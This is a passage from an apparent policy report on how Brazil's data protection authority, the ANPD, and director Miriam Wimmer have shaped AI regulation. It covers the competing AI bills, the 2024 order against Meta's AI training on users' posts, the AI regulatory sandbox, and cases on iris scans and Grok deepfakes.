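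Hélio Ferreira Moraes, of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce, took a position closer to Wimmer's. He worried about applying a single standard to health, insurance and finance, but he accepted an authority with general powers over questions that cut across sectors. He wanted its members to come from many disciplines, and he wanted the sectoral agencies to make the detailed risk assessments.

In the debate, Wimmer answered Spíndola's remark about ChatGPT by pointing to regulatory sandboxes. The ANPD had just opened a consultation on one for AI, and she said such trials could reconcile innovation with protecting rights. Spíndola publicly congratulated her on the initiative. But a sandbox helps only the organisations that take part, so it doesn't fully answer the fear that general rules would keep products off the market.

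In her closing remarks, Wimmer warned that Congress was also considering bills on online platforms and disinformation, and that dealing with each one separately could create conflicting powers or ignore bodies that already had relevant ones. Balbino agreed that Congress should coordinate this work. Both thought Brazil's digital rules were fragmented, but they disagreed about how soon to choose a body to coordinate them.

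### Harm without personal data

A data protection authority may seem the wrong body to regulate AI that harms people without using their data. Wimmer partly answered this objection in the debate by saying that the settings with the greatest risks for individuals were also those that process personal data intensively. This is plausible for credit, recruitment and social benefits, but less so for a driverless car or a system that controls the electricity supply.

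The SIA reduces the problem by leaving such systems largely to transport or energy regulators. But the ANPD would have to regulate whatever had no regulator of its own. That could include developers of general-purpose AI models, which pose dangers such as cyberattacks. Congress can give the ANPD legal power over these risks, but the ANPD would still have to hire people who understand them.

### The government's own bill

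Another objection concerned Congress's right to choose the ANPD. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise bodies of the federal executive. A court might therefore strike down an SIA designed by senators for what lawyers call a defect of initiative.

The government responded with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025). CGI.br, the internet steering committee on which Wimmer once served, explains that the government filed it to avoid the defect. This works only if Congress passes the bill or bases the final law on it.

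Marques Junior (2025), in *Mensagem 1.845, de 8 de dezembro de 2025 da Presidência da República*, reproduced the bill's full text when he asked the Brazilian bar institute to study it. The bill puts a new council, the CBIA, at the top of the system. The heads of the ANPD and up to five ministries would sit on it. The council would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, which the ANPD and the sectoral authorities would carry out. One advisory committee would represent civil society and business, and another would represent scientists.

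The ANPD would write binding general rules on what companies must disclose about their AI, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It would publish a consolidated list of high-risk uses. It would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish in activities without a sectoral regulator. In other activities, those powers would belong to the sectoral authorities, which could also add high-risk uses, order audits and reclassify systems.

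The bill keeps all four parts of the 2023 design but moves power away from the ANPD in two directions. The council is closer to Pontes's idea than to Wimmer's. Wimmer had also assigned policy to ministers, but under the bill they could set guidelines for regulation itself, and the ANPD could have one seat on the council to their five. The bill also removes the ANPD's exclusive power to impose penalties and does not give it the final say on how to interpret the law.

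In the bank example, the Central Bank, as the sectoral authority, would decide whether using postcodes broke the AI law. The ANPD could propose a joint investigation or an agreement on how to divide the work, and the council could issue guidelines on coordination. But the ANPD would keep its powers under the LGPD, so it could still find that the same model used personal data to discriminate. The bank might satisfy one regulator and be found in breach by the other. Wimmer wanted a central authority to prevent this kind of conflict.

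A limited central role has support outside the government. CGI.br has welcomed both the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD as coordinator. In its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA*, it adds that the system must respect the legal powers of the sectoral regulators.

Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed the Chamber's 2025 hearings and found that the deputies had yet to choose between creating a new regulator and strengthening the ANPD and Anatel. As of early December 2026, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not issued a report showing which he preferred.

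### Independence and capacity

The state has since met Wimmer's condition, at least formally. Provisional measure 1.317 turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency in September 2025, almost two years after her speech. A law followed, and then decree 12.881 in March 2026. Agency status brings the safeguards the ANPD had asked Gomes to write into the AI bill, including freedom from hierarchical control and fixed terms for directors. These safeguards depend on directors being appointed, however, and at the start of December the ANPD had an interim president and no named successor to Wimmer.

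The ANPD's capacity has grown less evenly. Most of its newer staff are on loan or on temporary contracts, so their expertise could leave with them, and most of its sanctioning cases are unfinished. It has also finished or closed only two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda. Unfinished items may be close to completion, but the figure matters especially for AI because a coordinator would first have to write the general rules that everyone else depends on. The ANPD would also have to do this work alongside its duties under a 2025 law that protects children online.

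These weaknesses support Balbino's warning that institutions take years to mature, but they are a weaker argument for choosing another regulator. A new AI authority would start with no staff or procedures, and Anatel's longer experience is mostly in telecommunications. The backlog of cases does count against the version of the role that the ANPD requested in May 2024, because the ANPD would be the only body able to impose the AI law's penalties and would have to handle cases against banks, hospitals and telephone companies. The government's bill would spread that work among the sectoral regulators, but it would give up the single final interpretation on which Wimmer had based her case.

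## How the ANPD has applied data protection law to AI

While Congress debated who should regulate AI, the ANPD was regulating some uses of AI under the LGPD. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Wimmer wrote the reasoning for that order, and six months later she wrote the vote that approved the ANPD's regulatory sandbox for AI. The ANPD has been much slower to write general rules.

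### The Meta order of July 2024

In the spring of 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on what people posted on Facebook and Instagram. The new policy covered text, captions, photos and videos but not private messages, according to Lima and Augustini in *O caso ANPD v. Meta*. It took effect on 26 June in Brazil, which had 102 million active Facebook users. By then Meta had paused the same plan in the European Union because Ireland's data protection commission objected.

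The consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority that Meta had neither specified a purpose nor obtained users' consent. The ANPD opened an inspection, and its enforcement staff proposed an emergency order. Wimmer was the rapporteur. On 2 July the board adopted the legal reasoning in her Vote 11/2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*.

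Wimmer's vote began with Meta's legal basis. The LGPD requires one for every use of personal data, and Meta relied on legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its interest. This basis does not cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. She argued that photos, videos and posts could reveal all of these. Even with ordinary data, a company has to respect people's reasonable expectations. Users had shared their posts mainly with friends and family, sometimes years earlier, and could not have expected Meta to train an AI model on them.

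She also objected to the way Meta had announced the change. It told Europeans by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find the new policy in its privacy centre. People without accounts were even less likely to hear of it, although other people's posts might contain their data. Europeans could reach the objection form in three clicks, while Brazilians needed eight steps to object, the last of which was to fill in the form and justify the objection. Lima and Augustini note that the ANPD had recommended simpler procedures in 2021, when it examined a change to WhatsApp's policy.

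The last ground was children's data, which companies may use only in the child's best interest. Meta had not explained how AI training would benefit children or how the company would reduce the risks to them. Lima and Augustini read this part of Wimmer's vote as a criticism of Meta for not showing that it had parents' consent. The Future of Privacy Forum instead reports that the LGPD allows a company to rely on legitimate interest for children's data, but that Meta had not shown that it had weighed that interest against the child's.

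These findings were preliminary. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), which supported the decision, quotes Wimmer's reference to "strong indications" (author's translation) against Meta. Such indications were enough for a preventive order, which is meant to stop serious harm while an inspection continues.

The board's order suspended the training and the part of the policy that dealt with generative AI. Meta had five working days to prove that it had complied, and faced a fine of R$50,000 for each day it did not.

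### Wimmer's interview and Meta's reply

Wimmer explained the order to journalists the same day. In the interview, she defended a specific AI law and said the ANPD could enforce it. Congresso em Foco reported that her reason for choosing the ANPD was the close relationship between AI and data protection. She also said the daily fine matched the amount the Superior Court of Justice had used in cases involving Meta.

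The order supported Wimmer's case for the ANPD as AI regulator better than her case for a new law. The authority acted within a week against one of the world's largest AI developers, but it did so under a law Brazil already had.

Meta said it was disappointed and called the decision a setback for innovation and competition in AI that would delay the technology's benefits for Brazilians. It had made much the same complaint in Europe, where it also said it was more transparent than Google and OpenAI, which had trained their models on public data too. Wimmer thought it natural for the company to object. She said the ANPD did not want to prevent innovation, but that innovation had to respect fundamental rights. She added that when the ANPD finds breaches of the LGPD, "we do not have the option of not acting" (author's translation).

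### Why the board lifted the order

Meta asked the board to withdraw the order or give it more time. On 10 July the board kept the suspension, following the reasoning of another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had promised safeguards but had not said when it would introduce them or shown that any were working. But the board accepted that Meta could not confirm a complete halt by the original deadline, and gave it five more working days.

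On 30 August the board approved a compliance plan and let the training resume, except on the data of anyone under 18. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before it began using their data. It also promised a shorter route to the objection form, for people with and without accounts. It would replace identifying details with codes or similar substitutes early in training and take measures to stop anyone from working out whose data it had used. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

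These terms dealt with most of Wimmer's objections about transparency and the right to object, but did much less about the legal basis. In July the board had accepted her argument that legitimate interest could not cover sensitive data. In August it let Meta resume training on posts that might contain such data, provided people could opt out, and left the legal question to the main inspection. Removing names reduces the danger to individuals but does not make legitimate interest a valid basis for using sensitive data.

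The Future of Privacy Forum identified two other gaps. It was unclear whether Meta had already trained its model on Brazilians' data before the suspension and, if so, what would happen to that data. The August decision also did not detail how Meta would exclude minors' data, which is difficult when adults post photos of their children.

The emergency power quickly got Brazilians protections closer to those Meta had offered in Europe. But because the case moved from an order to a negotiated plan in two months, it produced no final ruling that other AI developers could follow.

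### Wimmer's vote on the sandbox

The ANPD had meanwhile been preparing a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a few organisations test AI systems with its help. It began this work in May 2023 with CAF, a Latin American development bank, and consulted the public from October to December. According to LegisMap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*, the ANPD received 71 contributions, including 35 from private companies or business groups and 10 from civil society.

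Wimmer, who had promoted the sandbox at the Senate hearing in 2023, was chosen by lot as its rapporteur in November 2024. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, Wimmer (2024) recommended approving the call for participants with changes, and at least two other directors voted with her in January 2025. Because she signed the reasoning herself, it is good evidence of how she thinks a regulator should treat new technology.

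The main purpose was to test ways of making AI more transparent, so that companies could give people the information about automated decisions that article 20 of the LGPD requires. The draft had defined algorithmic transparency as a set of technical and administrative measures inside computer systems. Wimmer redefined it as providing clear and accessible information that helps people understand a system's results. Under her definition, a company's explanations had to be useful to the people affected, so installing the right software would not be enough on its own.

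The programme would last 20 months and take up to three participants. A committee of ANPD staff would score applications on innovation, use of techniques that promote transparency, and benefit to society. Public bodies, startups and projects using generative AI would receive extra points. Wimmer extended the application period from 15 to 45 days and removed a requirement for company owners to declare their personal good standing, which she considered disproportionate.

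The LGPD would still apply in full to sandbox participants. However, if testing revealed a breach, the ANPD would not open a sanctioning case against participants that followed the rules and its advice promptly and in good faith. The draft already treated such breaches as matters for guidance and prevention, and Wimmer added the explicit promise not to open a case to make the sandbox more attractive. She also added a rule that taking part would not certify a company's data processing as lawful. Testing would have to take place in a restricted setting, away from the open market.

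Another of her changes could work against that promise. The draft barred directors and enforcement staff from the sandbox committee, but Wimmer's version gave preference to including representatives of both. Enforcement staff can recognise breaches, but participants may be less candid about their problems when those staff are present.

### What the participants are testing

The ANPD opened applications for its AI regulatory sandbox in June 2025 and chose three companies that October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. They were Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld. Prevvine came fourth in the ANPD's *Resultado final* (2025), a tenth of a point behind IA Greenworld, but had taken the third spot by the time testing began.

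Metatext makes a security platform for generative AI and autonomous agents. Its trial will examine how transparent the tool is and whether the bank customers' data it receives stays anonymous during processing. Synapse is testing a system that uses real-time data to manage the flow of rail passengers. Prevvine has a medical assistant based on language models adapted for Brazil. In its trial, five health professionals from different parts of the country will each write 30 prompts and assess the answers.

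The University of São Paulo is running the tests with the ANPD in six cycles. The first began on 18 March 2026 and was only preparatory, so the ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* contains no test results. The teams connected Prevvine's system to evaluation software, set up a secure link to Synapse and reduced the scope of Metatext's project so it could take part. They also found that the sandbox needed guidance on synthetic data, which can replace real people's data in tests.

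The sandbox may also be a small test of the coordination that Wimmer proposed for AI regulation. The ANPD noted that Prevvine's product may have to meet other rules for its industry, and one of the project's forms covers which sectoral authorities are involved and where their powers overlap. But the sandbox is a slow and narrow way to help AI developers in general, since almost two and a half years passed between the start of the public consultation and the first cycle, and only three companies are taking part.

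### The unfinished rule on automated decisions

The ANPD could help many more organisations by issuing a regulation. According to slides it prepared for the Chamber of Deputies, the ANPD put AI on its agenda for 2023 and 2024 and kept it there for the next two years. In 2024 it called for contributions on AI and the review of automated decisions, and its staff analysed the responses in Technical Note 12/2025. The note does not bind companies the way a regulation approved by the board would.

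By October 2026, the ANPD had still not issued a rule on AI. In a planning note for the next agenda, the authority counted AI among the items still in progress (ANPD, 2026).

New responsibilities probably explain part of the delay. The ANPD had to add three items to its agenda after Congress passed the 2025 law protecting children online, and decrees issued in May 2026 gave it further duties over internet platforms. The sandbox may also have held up the rule. Its organisers meant it to supply evidence for the regulatory impact analysis, a study of a rule's likely effects done before the rule is issued, but testing began only in 2026. Waiting for Congress could also be sensible, since an AI law might soon replace parts of any new regulation. The ANPD's advisory council has asked it to coordinate its work on the LGPD with the future AI law.

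The ANPD's proposed agenda for 2027 and 2028 includes one action on preventing bias in automated processing and another on the right to have automated decisions reviewed. The second would cover transparency, explanations and human review. If the ANPD keeps to this plan, it may settle whether a person must carry out the review, a question Wimmer and Doneda discussed in 2021. The enforcement department also suggested rules on AI that infers people's emotions, behaviour or sensitive characteristics.

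The ANPD (2026) took comments on the proposed agenda until 16 October. Wimmer's term ends in December, so she is unlikely to vote on the resulting rules unless she returns to the board.

In the meantime, the ANPD can still enforce article 20 case by case, but companies have to work out for themselves what it requires.

### Iris scans and school cameras

The ANPD has also supervised technologies connected with AI by regulating the use of biometric data, such as face or iris scans. In January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans, which the company uses to let people prove online that they are human. The LGPD requires consent to be freely given, and the payment could influence people's decision to consent.

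On 24 March 2025 Wimmer and the other directors voted with the rapporteur, Miola, on a petition about a preventive measure, probably in the iris-scanning case, according to the ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo 10/2025* (2025). Her vote shows that she agreed with the outcome, but the votes she wrote as rapporteur in the Meta and sandbox cases are much better evidence of her reasoning.

The ANPD has also opened an inquiry into facial recognition in schools in the state of Paraná, though there is no sign that Wimmer had a leading part in it. Facial recognition is another topic proposed for the 2027–2028 agenda.

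### Fake images, chatbots and the limits of the LGPD

A case about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raised the question of how far the LGPD applies to what an AI system produces. In January 2026 Idec, the children's rights group Instituto Alana and the presidency's digital policy secretariat complained to the ANPD about Grok, which people were using to make sexualised images of real people. The ANPD's enforcement staff had already run repeated tests and concluded that the authority had power to act. Wimmer had no visible role in their analysis.

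The ANPD explained in its planning note that fake images normally depend on photographs, videos, voices or other material that identifies a real person. Because such images can involve personal data, the LGPD can apply to generating them as well as to training the model.

Decree 12.976 of May 2026 sets safety standards for image generators more directly than the LGPD, which was not written for that purpose. The decree requires measures to prevent or reduce the creation of sexual deepfakes and other synthetic content used against women and girls. Under a companion decree on internet platforms, the ANPD has since begun monitoring apps that generate intimate images and is also asking app stores for information. The companies' duties under these rules include managing risks and moderating content, whether or not they have mishandled anyone's data.

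Chatbots for children show the limits of data protection more clearly. A chatbot could have a valid legal basis for all the data it uses and still encourage a child to become emotionally dependent on it. A 2026 decree under the children's law addresses this kind of risk, and the ANPD plans to write rules on manipulation, emotional attachment and telling children that they are talking to a machine.

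The Meta case left a similar gap for adults. The ANPD examined which data Meta used to train its model and how it informed people about this, but not whether the finished model would be safe or fair. The AI bill as filed in 2023 would at least have made Meta assess the model's risks before releasing it.

The ANPD has therefore gained some of the powers over AI that Wimmer wanted for it, but only for particular groups and harms, and partly by decree. A future president could revoke the decrees without Congress, so these powers are less secure than they would be under an AI law.
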